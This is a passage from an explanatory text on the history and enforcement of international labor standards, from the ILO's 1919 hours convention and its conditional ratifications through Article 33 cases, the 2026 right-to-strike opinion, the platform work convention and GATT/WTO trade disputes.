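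Britain was especially keen on the new organization, mainly because it was one of Europe's leading industrial nations. Huberman and Minns (2005) estimate in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* that full-time British workers averaged 56 hours a week in 1913, compared with 62 in France and 62.5 in Italy. A country with shorter hours stands to gain if its competitors have to shorten theirs, because that raises their costs, as it did with rival mills.

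The founders put several of these motives into the preamble to the ILO's constitution. They wrote that lasting peace requires social justice, and that bad working conditions cause unrest that threatens peace. They also made the argument from competition, that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve their own.

Historians generally give most weight to the war and the fear of revolution. The International Institute of Social History's *ILO Histories* calls the war and the revolutionary wave "powerful inspirations" for the founding. Van Daele, in *Engineering Social Peace*, points to the core founders, who already knew one another from prewar reform networks such as the 1900 association. These accounts are compatible. Fear of revolution explains the timing, but a frightened government could have passed an eight-hour law at home without seeking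 a treaty. The reformers already had a reason to want treaties as well as domestic laws.

### From a vote to an obligation

Each member sends four delegates to the ILO's conference, two from the government and one each from employers and workers. The delegates vote individually, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If all the worker delegates vote for a convention and all the employer delegates vote against, it needs the support of at least five in six government delegates to pass.

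A convention can therefore pass even if some governments oppose it. Few states would have joined an organization that could impose laws on them this way, so the vote settles only the text. Under the 1919 rules, each government then had to bring the convention before whatever authority could legislate on it, normally within a year, but that authority was free to refuse. Only states that ratified the convention were bound by it.

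The treaty did not specify who this authority was in each country, and British MPs were soon arguing about it. In Hansard (1921), a speaker who had helped draft the treaty explained that the wording had to suit about forty countries. He doubted that Siam had a parliament, and the drafters had not known whether American legislation would have to begin in Congress or in the states. The American question was difficult because the Supreme Court had struck down the first federal child labor law in 1918.

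### Forty-eight hours, with exceptions

The ILO's first conference opened in Washington in October 1919. Delegates from 40 nations agreed on six conventions in four weeks (Cobble 2018, *The Other ILO Founders*). The first was the *Convention (No.1) Limiting the Hours of Work in Industrial Undertakings* (1919). It covered mines, factories, construction and land transport, but not managers or family businesses.

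The limits were fairly flexible. Workers could do nine hours on some days if they did fewer than eight on others. Shift workers could exceed the limits if their hours averaged out over three weeks, and workers on processes that had to run day and night could average 56 hours a week. Governments could allow overtime up to a fixed maximum, paid at no less than one and a quarter times the normal rate. They could also suspend the convention in a war or other national emergency. Employers had to fix working hours in advance, and employing anyone outside those hours became an offence, much as under the British fixed day of 1850.

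Several countries got easier terms.

| Country | Terms | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 57 hours a week, 60 in raw silk; 48 for under-15s and underground miners | Never |
| India | 60 hours a week in larger factories, mines and some railway work | July 1921 |
| Greece | 48 hours, but many industries could wait until 1923 or 1924 | November 1920 |
| Romania | 48 hours, but could wait until July 1924 | June 1921 |
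| China, Persia, Siam | No limit for the time being | Did not apply |

The convention took effect with its second ratification, on June 13, 1921. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Convention concerning Limiting hours of work in industrial undertakings*, shows that Greece, Romania and India were the first three states to ratify. All three had secured either a delay or a higher limit. Only Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also ratified it before 1924.

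The exceptions made it easier for poorer countries to join, but they preserved much of the competition that richer countries feared. A British cotton mill on a 48-hour week would still have competed with Indian mills working 60 hours and Japanese mills working 57. Japan did not join even though its limit was nine hours above the general one.

### Britain's refusal

In February 1921 the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that Britain would not ratify the Washington convention on maternity because existing law already largely met its aims. According to Hansard (1921), the government was still discussing the hours convention with a joint committee of employers and workers, while the other four Washington conventions were on their way to ratification.

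George Barnes, a Glasgow MP who had served on the peace conference's labor commission, moved that the government should submit the conventions to Parliament. An amendment to his motion, recorded in Hansard (1921), would have declared it "not expedient in existing circumstances" to legislate on hours. Britain was in a severe slump at the time, and it never ratified the hours convention.

British hours were already among the shortest in Europe, and a common limit of 48 a week would have forced larger changes on most competitors, so foreign competition doesn't obviously explain why Britain did not ratify the treaty. British employers and unions set most men's hours by agreement and could renegotiate them as they liked. Ratification would have required Britain to write the limit into criminal law, cap overtime and set a minimum rate of pay for it. A government could reasonably accept the 48-hour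 week and still object to enforcing it this way.

### Waiting for rivals

Four countries made a conditional ratification, one that takes effect only when named other states also ratify. Hansard (1938) lists their conditions.

| State | Ratified | Bound only when these states had also ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | June 1924 | The main industrial states of Europe in the ILO, and neighbors with which it had economic relations |
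| Italy | October 1924 | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | August 1925 | Any three of the "States of chief industrial importance" |
| France | June 1927 | Germany and Britain |

In principle, conditional ratification is a good way out of a collective action problem. If the mills in the cotton town were countries, one that shortened its hours alone would earn 3, compared with 6 if nobody did. Conditional ratification removes this risk, because the country keeps its long hours until the others join. It also removes the temptation to stay out. If every other country has ratified on condition that all do, the last one cannot earn 10 by working long hours while the rest work short ones, because the rest will not start without it. It can only choose between 8 for everyone and 6 for everyone, so it should ratify.

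This works only if the last country prefers the common rule on the terms offered. If it doesn't, perhaps because it dislikes the overtime rules, it can block everyone else. The more states a condition names, the more likely this becomes. If each named state had a 70 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, France's condition would be met 49 percent of the time and Italy's only 17 percent. Because the conditions differed, ratification by Britain and Germany would have bound France but left Italy waiting for Switzerland, which never joined.

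Even countries that want the rule can block one another. Suppose two states each promise to be bound once the other has ratified. If a conditional ratification counts as ratifying, both are bound as soon as the second state makes its promise. If each state requires the other to ratify unconditionally first, neither is ever bound. A treaty can avoid this by listing the states whose consent it needs and binding them all on the same day, but the hours convention had no such clause.

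A conditional ratification also did not show whether a government was sincere, because the government could tell workers that it had ratified the convention and assure employers that nothing would change until Britain and Germany acted. Conditions could remain in place after there was no longer any chance of meeting them. Germany left the ILO in 1935, but France and Italy were still officially waiting for Germany in March 1938, when an MP asked the Minister of Labour to find out what terms Germany would accept.

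Some countries ratified without waiting for their rivals. Belgium did so unconditionally in 1926, although it had France and Germany as neighbors. Spain ratified with a reservation in 1929 and withdrew the reservation in October 1931, a few months after becoming a republic. The signatories of the match convention had also gone ahead without some of their rivals, but they could block imports of those rivals' matches, while the hours convention gave its members no protection against goods from countries with longer hours.

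By March 1938, 18 states had ratified the hours convention unconditionally. A 1948 New Zealand parliamentary paper, *List of Conventions Giving Number of Ratifications of Each Convention*, gives a total of 25, which matches those 18 plus the four conditional ratifications and three later ones. Of the six Washington conventions, only the maternity convention had fewer, with 17, while the other four had 30 to 32 each. Governments were therefore willing to ratify labor treaties, but less willing to ratify the two that probably cost employers most. The British treaty record now lists about 50 states that have ratified the hours convention or inherited it from a predecessor state. The ILO has 187 members, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

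### Hours fell anyway

Hours fell sharply whether or not countries ratified. These are Huberman and Minns's estimates for full-time production workers.

| Country | Weekly hours, 1913 | Weekly hours, 1929 | Position on the convention in 1929 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Belgium | 59.5 | 48.2 | Ratified |
| France | 62.0 | 48.0 | Ratified conditionally |
| Italy | 62.5 | 48.8 | Ratified conditionally |
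| Germany | 57.0 | 46.0 | Not ratified |
| Switzerland | 56.3 | 48.5 | Not ratified |
| United Kingdom | 56.0 | 47.0 | Not ratified |
| United States | 58.3 | 48.0 | Not ratified, not an ILO member |

The figures for the two years come from different kinds of records, so the exact size of each fall is uncertain. But the average European week shortened by only 8 hours between 1870 and 1913, and then by 10 in the next 16 years. Higher wages can explain only a little of the later fall. In Huberman and Minns's data for 1870 to 1900, workers who earned 10 percent more worked about 1 percent fewer hours. At that rate, wages would have had to rise sixfold to shorten the week by those 10 hours.

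National politics and bargaining better explain the shorter hours. Germany introduced the eight-hour day by decree in November 1918 and France by law in April 1919, before the Washington conference met. In Britain and the United States, workers gained shorter hours mostly by bargaining with employers. Huberman and Minns also point to the spread of the vote and of unions in Europe. They credit the ILO with adding to the pressure for a common standard. A union could cite the 48-hour week in negotiations even if its government had not ratified the convention. But a standard that countries had adopted separately was easy to relax. By the mid-1920s, Switzerland and Belgium had loosened their commitment to the standard, and Belgium ratified the convention at about the same time.

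Evidence from before the war also suggests that Bismarck exaggerated the danger of acting first. In *Working Hours of the World Unite*, Huberman (2004) found no race to the bottom in working hours from 1870 to 1913, a period of rapidly growing trade. Belgium began with the longest working year and Britain with the shortest, and by 1913 some continental countries were approaching British hours. However, he found only partial evidence of a race to the top, because each country's laws and labor politics shaped how it responded to trade.

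Huberman and Meissner (2010), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, used yearly data on pairs of countries to test whether trade helped labor laws spread from one to the other. They found that it did, especially among the industrial countries of Europe, which sold one another similar goods. A French machine might differ enough from a German one to keep its buyers if labor laws raised its price slightly, but a wheat farmer had no such protection. Countries could also use access to their markets to encourage trading partners to adopt similar laws. The pressure to copy was weak in the Americas and Australasia, which exported more uniform goods.

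These findings are consistent with the argument from competition. Governments that copied their trading partners may have felt able to act because their rivals had already done so, as they would have under conditional ratification, but without a treaty. Most of them also made small changes, and a country that moved far ahead of its rivals might have fared worse.

In 1927 France refused to be bound to a 48-hour week unless Germany and Britain were bound too. In 1936 a new left-wing government introduced a 40-hour week alone, hoping to share out work during the Depression. By 1938 the average French working week was 39 hours, while those in Germany and Britain were still about 48.5. That November, another French government relaxed the law, largely to speed up rearmament against Germany.

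## Can the ILO make governments keep their promises?

Belgium ratified the hours convention in 1926, at about the time it was relaxing its own 48-hour rule. That year the ILO decided to set up a Committee of Experts, which still checks whether governments keep the conventions they have ratified. The ILO can question a government, investigate it and publish the findings, but it cannot fine anyone or overturn a national law. Its strongest measure, under Article 33 of its constitution, is to recommend action against a state that ignores an investigation. It has done so three times, twice against Myanmar and once against Belarus.

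### A complaint that took 36 years

Burma, now Myanmar, ratified the Forced Labour Convention in 1955. Two colonial laws still let officials order villagers to do work for the state, such as carrying loads or building roads. A government that ratifies a convention must report regularly on its law and practice, and unions and employers can add comments. The Committee of Experts, now 20 independent lawyers, reads the reports and publishes its criticisms. It first criticized the Burmese laws in 1964. The government replied that officials no longer used these powers.

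A second committee, which meets at the ILO's annual conference, publicly questions about two dozen governments. Its employer and worker members choose the cases together. Myanmar had to answer to this committee several times in the 1990s, but its military government had little to fear from criticism in Geneva because it controlled the press at home.

In 1993 an international union confederation filed a representation against Myanmar. A representation is a formal claim that a state is breaking a convention it has ratified, and any organization of workers or employers can file one. A panel drawn from the Governing Body, the ILO's executive council, upheld the claim and told Myanmar to change its laws. If a government ignores such a finding, the Governing Body can do little more than publish the claim and the government's reply.

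In June 1996, 25 worker delegates to the conference took the more serious step of filing a complaint. The Governing Body appointed a commission of inquiry with three independent members. Myanmar refused to let them in, so they interviewed witnesses in neighboring countries. In 1998 they reported widespread and systematic forced labor and gave the government until May 1999 to change the laws. Myanmar told the ILO that it saw no difficulty in doing so, but it let the deadline pass without repealing them. In 2000 the conference invoked Article 33 for the first time, 36 years after the experts' first criticism.

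| Step | Who can start it | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Routine after ratification | Describe its law and practice |
| Conference discussion | Employer and worker members of the committee | Answer questions in public |
| Representation | Any organization of workers or employers | Nothing beyond a reply, which the ILO may publish |
| Complaint and commission of inquiry | A state that ratified the same convention, a conference delegate or the Governing Body | Accept the recommendations within three months or go to the International Court of Justice |
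| Article 33 | The Governing Body, with the conference's approval | Nothing new, but the ILO asks others to act |

A government that misses these deadlines breaks its obligations under the ILO constitution, but the ILO has no means of forcing it to comply.

### Article 33

Article 33 applies when a country disregards the recommendations of a commission of inquiry or a decision of the International Court of Justice, according to the trade publication Just Style. The 1919 rules let a commission propose economic measures against a defaulting government, until governments removed that wording in 1946. The Governing Body may now recommend whatever action it thinks wise, which could still include economic pressure, but each state decides whether to follow the recommendation.

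In its 2000 resolution, the ILO asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure they were not helping it use forced labor. The European Union had already withdrawn trade preferences in 1997, and the United States banned imports from the country in 2003. Myanmar ordered its officials to stop requisitioning labor, accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and let victims complain through the ILO in 2007. It replaced the two colonial laws in 2012, and the ILO lifted its remaining restrictions the next year.

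By then Myanmar's generals had begun a wider political opening, so it is hard to say how much of the change the ILO caused. But the commission's report gave the new government a specific list of changes to make. Villagers could also complain to the liaison officer, although the authorities jailed some who did so in the early years.

In 2004, a commission of inquiry reported that the government of Belarus was interfering with unions, and recommended that it register independent unions and protect them from reprisals. The European Union withdrew trade preferences in 2007. Belarus made few lasting changes, and in 2022 it dissolved its independent unions and jailed several of their leaders. The conference invoked Article 33 in June 2023, almost 19 years after the commission's report.

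The second Myanmar case moved faster. The military seized power in February 2021, and in 2023 a new commission of inquiry reported that the military was persecuting trade unionists and using forced labor. On June 5, 2025, the conference adopted another Article 33 resolution, the third in the ILO's history according to *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025), a statement by the regional union body ITUC-Asia Pacific. The human rights group Fortify Rights (2025) reported that the resolution urges governments, companies and unions to review investments and supply chains that may support the regime. It also covers weapons, jet fuel and flows of money to the military, and calls for protecting exiled trade unionists.

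The conference adopted the resolution by consensus, but China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) notes. China and Russia were among the states whose cooperation mattered most, because both have sold arms to Myanmar's military. Myanmar's labor ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any businesses, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025).

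The Governing Body was still following up the resolution in March 2026, when the EU made a statement to it on behalf of its member states. In November, almost 18 months after the resolution, unions were still asking the EU to withdraw Myanmar's trade benefits. *EU Myanmar trade* (2026), a statement by the global union federation IndustriALL, links those benefits to the military's funding. The same month, the Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar filed a new complaint with the ILO about the regime's tax and remittance demands. The ILO is due to consider it early in 2027 (Aung Naing, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands*, 2026).

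Article 33 leaves other states with their own collective action problem. A country that stops buying clothes from Myanmar pays more for them elsewhere, while the regime can sell to countries that ignore the resolution. If most large buyers acted together, the regime would lose far more, and each buyer could be more confident that its sacrifice was useful. The resolution gives states a common request and makes acting on it somewhat easier to defend politically, but it doesn't assure any of them that the others will act.

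### Does ratification change practice?

Myanmar and Belarus are extreme cases, and the ILO may have more influence on governments that want to be seen as law-abiding. Since 1964, the Committee of Experts has noted with satisfaction about 3,000 cases in which a government changed its law or practice after the committee's comments. Many of these changes were probably real improvements, but we can't tell from this count how many governments would have made them anyway, or how many ignored the committee.

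Comparing countries that ratified a convention with countries that did not is also misleading, because countries often ratify conventions they already comply with. The United States has a policy of ratifying an ILO convention only if American law and practice already conform to it. If every country did the same, ratifiers would have better standards than the rest even if ratification changed nothing.

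Suppose 6 percent of children work in one group of countries and 16 percent in another. The first group ratifies a convention on child labor, and ten years later the figures are 5 and 15 percent. Child labor fell by one percentage point in both groups, so the convention had no visible effect. A researcher who looked only at the later figures might still credit it with the 10-point gap, which was just as large before ratification. The working week likewise shortened both in countries that ratified the hours convention and in countries that did not. Even comparing changes can mislead, since a government may ratify just when it is about to build schools or hire inspectors for other reasons.

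Selection can also work the other way, because a government with poor standards may ratify to improve its reputation, particularly if it expects few consequences for breaking the rules. In *The Impact of ILO Conventions on Worker Rights* (2017), the political scientists Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton used statistical methods meant to account for states choosing whether to ratify. They found that ratification was associated with weaker protection of workers' rights. It would be surprising if signing a convention often made conditions worse, and no statistical adjustment can fully capture why a government signs. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from ratification alone.

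A better test would compare people covered by a convention with similar people who are not, as Moehling did with American 13- and 14-year-olds. For some conventions, it is too late to compare countries that have ratified with countries that have not. By August 2020, every ILO member had ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labor, making it the first convention to be universally ratified. The ILO and UNICEF estimated that about 79 million children were doing hazardous work that year.

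### The dispute over the right to strike

The conference committee depends on employers and workers agreeing on which governments to question. In 2012 they could not agree, and for the first time since the 1920s the committee examined no country's record. The employers objected that the Committee of Experts was treating the right to strike as part of Convention 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association that never mentions strikes. They argued that the experts could check whether governments kept the treaty but could not add to it.

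The experts were following an interpretation from 1952, when the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints about union rights, called the right to strike an essential part of those rights. Workers' representatives agreed, arguing that a union that cannot strike has little power to defend its members. A compromise between the two sides restored normal committee work but did not settle the legal question, which the Governing Body referred to the International Court of Justice in November 2023.

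On May 21, 2026, the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The convention lets unions organize their "activities" and "programmes," and the court reasoned that a strike can be one of those activities. It found support in two UN human rights treaties that most parties to Convention 87 have also joined. The drafting records were inconclusive. Most parties had accepted the ILO committees' interpretation, but several had challenged it, so the court could not say that all the parties agreed. It still said it could give "great weight" to the committees' views.

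Two of the dissenting judges made arguments close to the employers'. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports that Judge Peter Tomka thought the treaty protected how unions form and govern themselves, but not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion an exercise in advocacy rather than treaty interpretation.

The court did not decide what the right includes or when a government may limit it. So governments and employers can still disagree about whether a state may ban strikes in hospitals, require a ballot first or forbid workers to strike in support of another union. The advisory opinion also does not bind anyone, although national courts and the ILO's own committees are likely to rely on it. The Governing Body was due to consider what to do next in November 2026.

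The employers' complaint raises a difficulty for such treaties. A treaty is easy to evade if no outside body has the authority to interpret it, because each government will read it in its own favor. But governments may be more reluctant to ratify if they think a committee will later find duties in the text that they did not intend to accept. The court's opinion strengthens the committees' authority over states that have already ratified, and may make some other states more careful about joining.

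### A convention on platform work

On June 12, 2026, three weeks after the opinion, the conference adopted Convention 193, on people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it. According to a statement by RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and community enterprises, 11 governments abstained.

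The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whether or not they are legally employees, although only employees are entitled to the minimum wage. A government may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms where there are serious difficulties, but it must consult employers and workers first and explain its reasons to the ILO.

Three articles concern automated management. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, whether software will monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far this will affect their working conditions. Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly and respect basic labor rights. Article 15 lets workers ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access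 to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate," if an automated decision withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their work for the platform. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in carrying out these duties.

The convention does not define this phrase. Suppose a delivery platform's software closes 600 accounts a day, all 600 workers ask for a review, and the platform gives the job to one employee. In an eight-hour day, the employee has 48 seconds for each case, enough to look at the fraud score and click "confirm." A human is involved in every review, but few workers whose accounts were closed by mistake would get them back.

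De Stefano, a labor lawyer, argues that Article 15 requires more than this. He says the reviewer must be able to consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the decision, because a review that reuses the same data and logic is not a real review. This is a sensible interpretation, but governments do not have to accept it. De Stefano discloses that he advised the workers' side in the negotiations. He also notes that employer and worker representatives settled Article 15 in private, so a court would find few records of what the drafters meant by "appropriate".

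A platform might also avoid the article by having an employee approve the software's recommendation before closing an account, and then claiming that a person made the decision. EU data protection law has a similar weakness. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that one of the law's main safeguards applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision may therefore fall outside that safeguard if a person took part, even when the software's recommendation influenced it considerably.

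An inspector could easily check that someone's name appears on every decision, but it would be much harder to tell whether that person had thought about the case. Factory inspectors had a similar problem, since they could see a woman at her loom but not how long she had worked that day. A government could set rules that are easier to check, such as a minimum time per review or a requirement that the reviewer speak to the worker. It could also require platforms to report how many decisions their reviewers reverse, although a low number might mean either that reviewers gave the cases little thought or that the software was usually right.

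Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO convention on decent work in the platform economy*, an article by a trade union official, reports that delays in the negotiations kept the conference from adopting a companion resolution meant to lead to more detailed guidance. It also reports that Spanish law already requires employers to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms work. Unions have made little use of this right because neither they nor the labor inspectors have the expertise to examine the software.

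No country had ratified Convention 193 by November 9, 2026, according to ILO information cited in *Lula envia ao Congresso convenção que adiou julgamento no STF* (Macia, 2026). That day Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, sent the convention to Congress, which must approve it before he can ratify it. The convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot bind any country before late 2027. Countries that ratify it cannot leave until it has been in force for ten years.

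Even then, the ILO could not punish a state that broke the convention. But if a country ratifies the convention and writes it into national law, individuals may be able to take a platform to court, Le Poidevin reports for Reuters. A driver who lost an account could then ask a judge to decide what "appropriate human involvement" means, without waiting for a commission of inquiry.

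## May a country shut out goods because of how they were made?

The ILO cannot punish a government that breaks a labor convention, but other countries can refuse to buy its goods. Before the Second World War, international law did little to stop them, so a country with a forty-hour week could charge higher tariffs on goods from countries with longer hours. After the war, governments agreed on trade rules that limited this kind of discrimination, and they have argued ever since about whether to make an exception for labor standards.

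### The clause that never took effect

Article 7 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) stated that unfair labor conditions, "particularly in production for export, create difficulties in international trade." Each member promised to do whatever was appropriate and feasible to eliminate such conditions. The article tied fair standards to productivity, so a poor country would not have had to match British wages.

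According to Zandvliet's *Trade, investment and labour* (2019), Cuba proposed the clause and it caused little controversy. Uruguay wanted members to be free to protect their industries against goods from workplaces with substandard pay and conditions. The drafting committee instead required members to get the organization's approval first, and let them offset only their own losses. If a rival's unfair conditions cost a member $10 million in trade, it could withdraw trade benefits worth about that much. The drafters deliberately left "unfair" undefined, and Turkey's delegate thought definitions belonged in ILO conventions.

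The charter never took effect, mainly because of opposition in the US Senate. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments had negotiated as a stopgap, became the basis of world trade law instead. GATT forbids most import bans and generally requires a member to charge the same tariff on similar goods from all other members. Article XX lists the exceptions, and the only one that mentions labor lets countries restrict goods made by prisoners.

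GATT members still raised concerns about labor standards when it served their interests. When Japan applied to join in the early 1950s, members formally reviewed its labor laws and wages. Zandvliet notes that Japan's critics were concerned about the effects of low Japanese wages, not about whether Japanese workers had basic rights.

### The social clause dispute

A social clause is a provision in a trade agreement that ties market access to labor standards. In the 1990s, unions and some rich countries, including the United States, wanted one in the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT system in 1995.

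Their best argument was that the WTO, unlike the ILO, could authorize trade penalties. A government that jailed union organizers to hold down wages might take orders away from countries that did not, and a penalty could cancel that advantage. Most supporters wanted to protect only a few core rights, such as freedom to form unions and freedom from forced labor, so poor countries could still have paid low wages. Rich countries had also just secured WTO penalties for violating patents and copyrights, and unions could reasonably ask why workers deserved less protection. In *Remarks by the President in Telephone Interview with Seattle Post-Intelligencer Newspaper* (1999), a White House transcript, President Bill Clinton said hourly wages had fallen in some small Caribbean countries while their trade grew dramatically.

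Many developing countries thought a social clause would be protectionism in disguise. Cheap labor was one of their few advantages, and wages were low mostly because productivity was low. Rich countries had industrialized with long hours and child labor, and they were still using quotas to keep out foreign textiles. Some of the unions that wanted a clause represented workers who made the same goods as the countries it would penalize, so the clause could have been a way to raise rivals' costs. Sanctions might also put poor workers out of work. Clinton acknowledged that left-wing governments were among the opponents and that a clause "certainly could be used" for protectionism, though he did not think this was the American unions' aim.

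Ministers tried to settle the matter in Singapore in December 1996. The WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996) renewed their commitment to core labor standards but named the ILO as the body to set and deal with them. It rejected using labor standards for protectionism and declared that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question." It also created working groups on investment, competition and government procurement, but none on labor.

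According to Global Policy Forum, some developing countries had wanted the text not to mention labor, while others hoped it would close the subject for good. The subject stayed open, and Khor's *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin* describes delegations giving conflicting accounts of the agreement at press conferences as soon as the meeting ended.

The United States again asked for a working group at the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle. Most proposals for a social clause asked for no more than this, according to ITCILO's *The Social Clause*. But Clinton told a Seattle newspaper that the group should draw up core standards for every trade agreement, and that he would "ultimately" favor sanctions for breaking any part of such an agreement. Thailand's commerce minister warned that this could make some ministers walk away (PBS NewsHour's *Agendas Clash As Trade Talks Begin*, 1999).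 India rejected even a study group.

Labor was only one of the reasons the talks collapsed. PBS NewsHour's *Delegates Reflect After WTO Talks Break Down* (1999) also reports that African and Latin American delegates complained of being shut out of the negotiations, and that the EU's trade commissioner blamed the approaching American election. In 2001 ministers reaffirmed the Singapore text, and the WTO has never adopted a social clause.

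### Do weak standards win trade?

Both sides in this dispute assumed that weak labor standards help a country win trade or investment. Theory does not settle whether they do, or whether governments will weaken standards to compete. In a model by Im and McLaren (2021), stronger labor rights discourage foreign companies from investing but also transfer some of those companies' income to local workers. Globalization therefore gives a government reasons both to weaken those rights and to strengthen them.

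Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, tested whether countries weaken their labor standards when others do. This could happen even if weak standards attract no investment, as long as politicians believe they do. The study covered 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and used an index of 37 kinds of violations of workers' collective rights, such as limits on strikes. It compared each country's score with the average of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. If every other country's score fell by one point, the country's own score fell by about 0.41 points. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. The published version (2013), with 135 countries, reached similar conclusions.

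Standards may also fall together because of a shared cause, such as a debt crisis. Researchers often account for this by adjusting for each year separately, but when Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the relationship became strongly negative. They argue that this is an artifact of how they calculated the averages. They may be right, but the result still depends heavily on a technical choice.

Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, looked at a country's customers instead of its rivals. They expected exporters to adopt their customers' standards, as carmakers elsewhere had adapted to California's strict exhaust rules. They used much the same index for 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, and averaged the scores of each country's customers, weighted by how much each bought. If a country sends three-quarters of its exports to a customer whose labor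 laws score 24 and the rest to one whose laws score 12, its customers' average is 21. When this average was one point higher, the exporter's own laws scored about 0.3 points higher three years later. For labor practices the figure was 0.13, and there was no clear effect after one or two years.

Foreign customers can read a law, so a government can please them more easily by passing one than by enforcing it in thousands of factories. If both studies are right, developing countries tended to copy their customers' laws and their rivals' lax enforcement. However, the standards of an exporter's customers varied much more from one exporter to another than over time, so Greenhill and colleagues may partly have measured lasting differences between countries rather than the influence of customers.

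In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) doubted the evidence that countries lower their labor standards when their rivals do. Earlier researchers had treated countries as competitors even if they exported different goods, and had not separated the effects of falling standards from those of rising ones. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi gave more weight to rivals that exported large amounts of similar goods, and looked only at cases where those rivals' practices had worsened. They found no race to the bottom in two sets of about 140 countries, together covering 1985 to 2010. They also found no sign that governments delayed improvements until their rivals improved.

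Their study concerned competition for exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati mainly studied competition for investment, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. But there is little good evidence that trade generally drives labor standards down. If it doesn't, both sides at Seattle probably overestimated how much protecting unions in poor countries would hurt those countries and help workers in rich ones. Poor countries still had good reason to fear sanctions, because losing a market is costly even if weak standards never helped to win it.

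### Dolphins, turtles and seals

Even without a social clause, a country can ban goods made under bad conditions and defend the ban under GATT's exceptions. Trade lawyers distinguish what a good is from how it was made, which they call its process and production method, or PPM. A chemist can find white phosphorus in a match, but a can of tuna looks and tastes the same whether or not the crew killed dolphins while catching it.

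In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing boats surrounded the dolphins with nets to catch the tuna below. In 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico and other countries that allowed this. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel ruled against the ban. Sifonios and Ziegler (2020), in *“Tuna – Dolphin Forever”?*, explain that the panel's approach left almost no room for restrictions based on how goods were made. The panel worried that countries could otherwise use access to their markets to dictate one another's policies. In 1918 Justice Day had raised much the same objection to the first federal child labor law. In 1994 a second panel rejected an American embargo on countries that bought tuna from Mexico.

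Neither ruling became binding, because GATT members had to adopt panel reports by consensus and the United States would not agree. Environmental groups wanted governments to rewrite the trade rules, but Knox's *Judicial Resolution of Trade/Environment Conflicts* notes that the trade agreements of the 1990s did little or nothing to include their proposals. That left the question to judges. The WTO made rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them, and created an Appellate Body to hear appeals.

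In 1998 the Appellate Body took a different approach to a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had challenged the ban. The judges accepted that a country could sometimes make access to its market depend on an exporter's policies, and noted that the turtles migrated through American waters. But they ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four Asian countries, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only four months. It had also refused shrimp caught with the devices if the boat's government did not require them. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, and made a serious effort to negotiate.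 In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

In 2009 the European Union banned most seal products, including those from seals hunted abroad, because many Europeans thought the hunts were cruel. Canada and Norway complained. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, an exception allowed under Article XX. The EU still lost, because its exemption for Inuit hunters in practice favored those in Greenland over those in Canada. It then changed the exemptions but kept the ban.

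The tuna dispute continued over the American "dolphin-safe" label. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the label's rules treated Mexico unfairly because they were stricter in the eastern Pacific than in other waters. As Sifonios and Ziegler point out, the United States could comply by tightening the rules elsewhere, without relaxing the ones Mexico disliked. It did so, and the WTO upheld the revised label in 2018. Upholding the label was a smaller step than allowing a ban, because Mexico could still sell unlabeled tuna in the United States.

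### A ban on goods made by children

A country that banned rugs made with the help of children under 14 would probably break GATT's general rules, so it would need an exception. The exception for prison labor would apply only if the children were prisoners.

The public morals exception is the most promising ground. WTO panels define public morals as a community's "standards of right and wrong conduct," a phrase that ILAW Network's *Recognising the ILO Fundamental Labour Rights at the WTO* (2022) calls canonical. If Europeans' concern for seals in Canada counts, it is hard to see why their concern about child labor abroad should not. However, the judges in the seal case left open whether the exception has geographical limits, partly because the EU's ban also covered hunting within its own territory.

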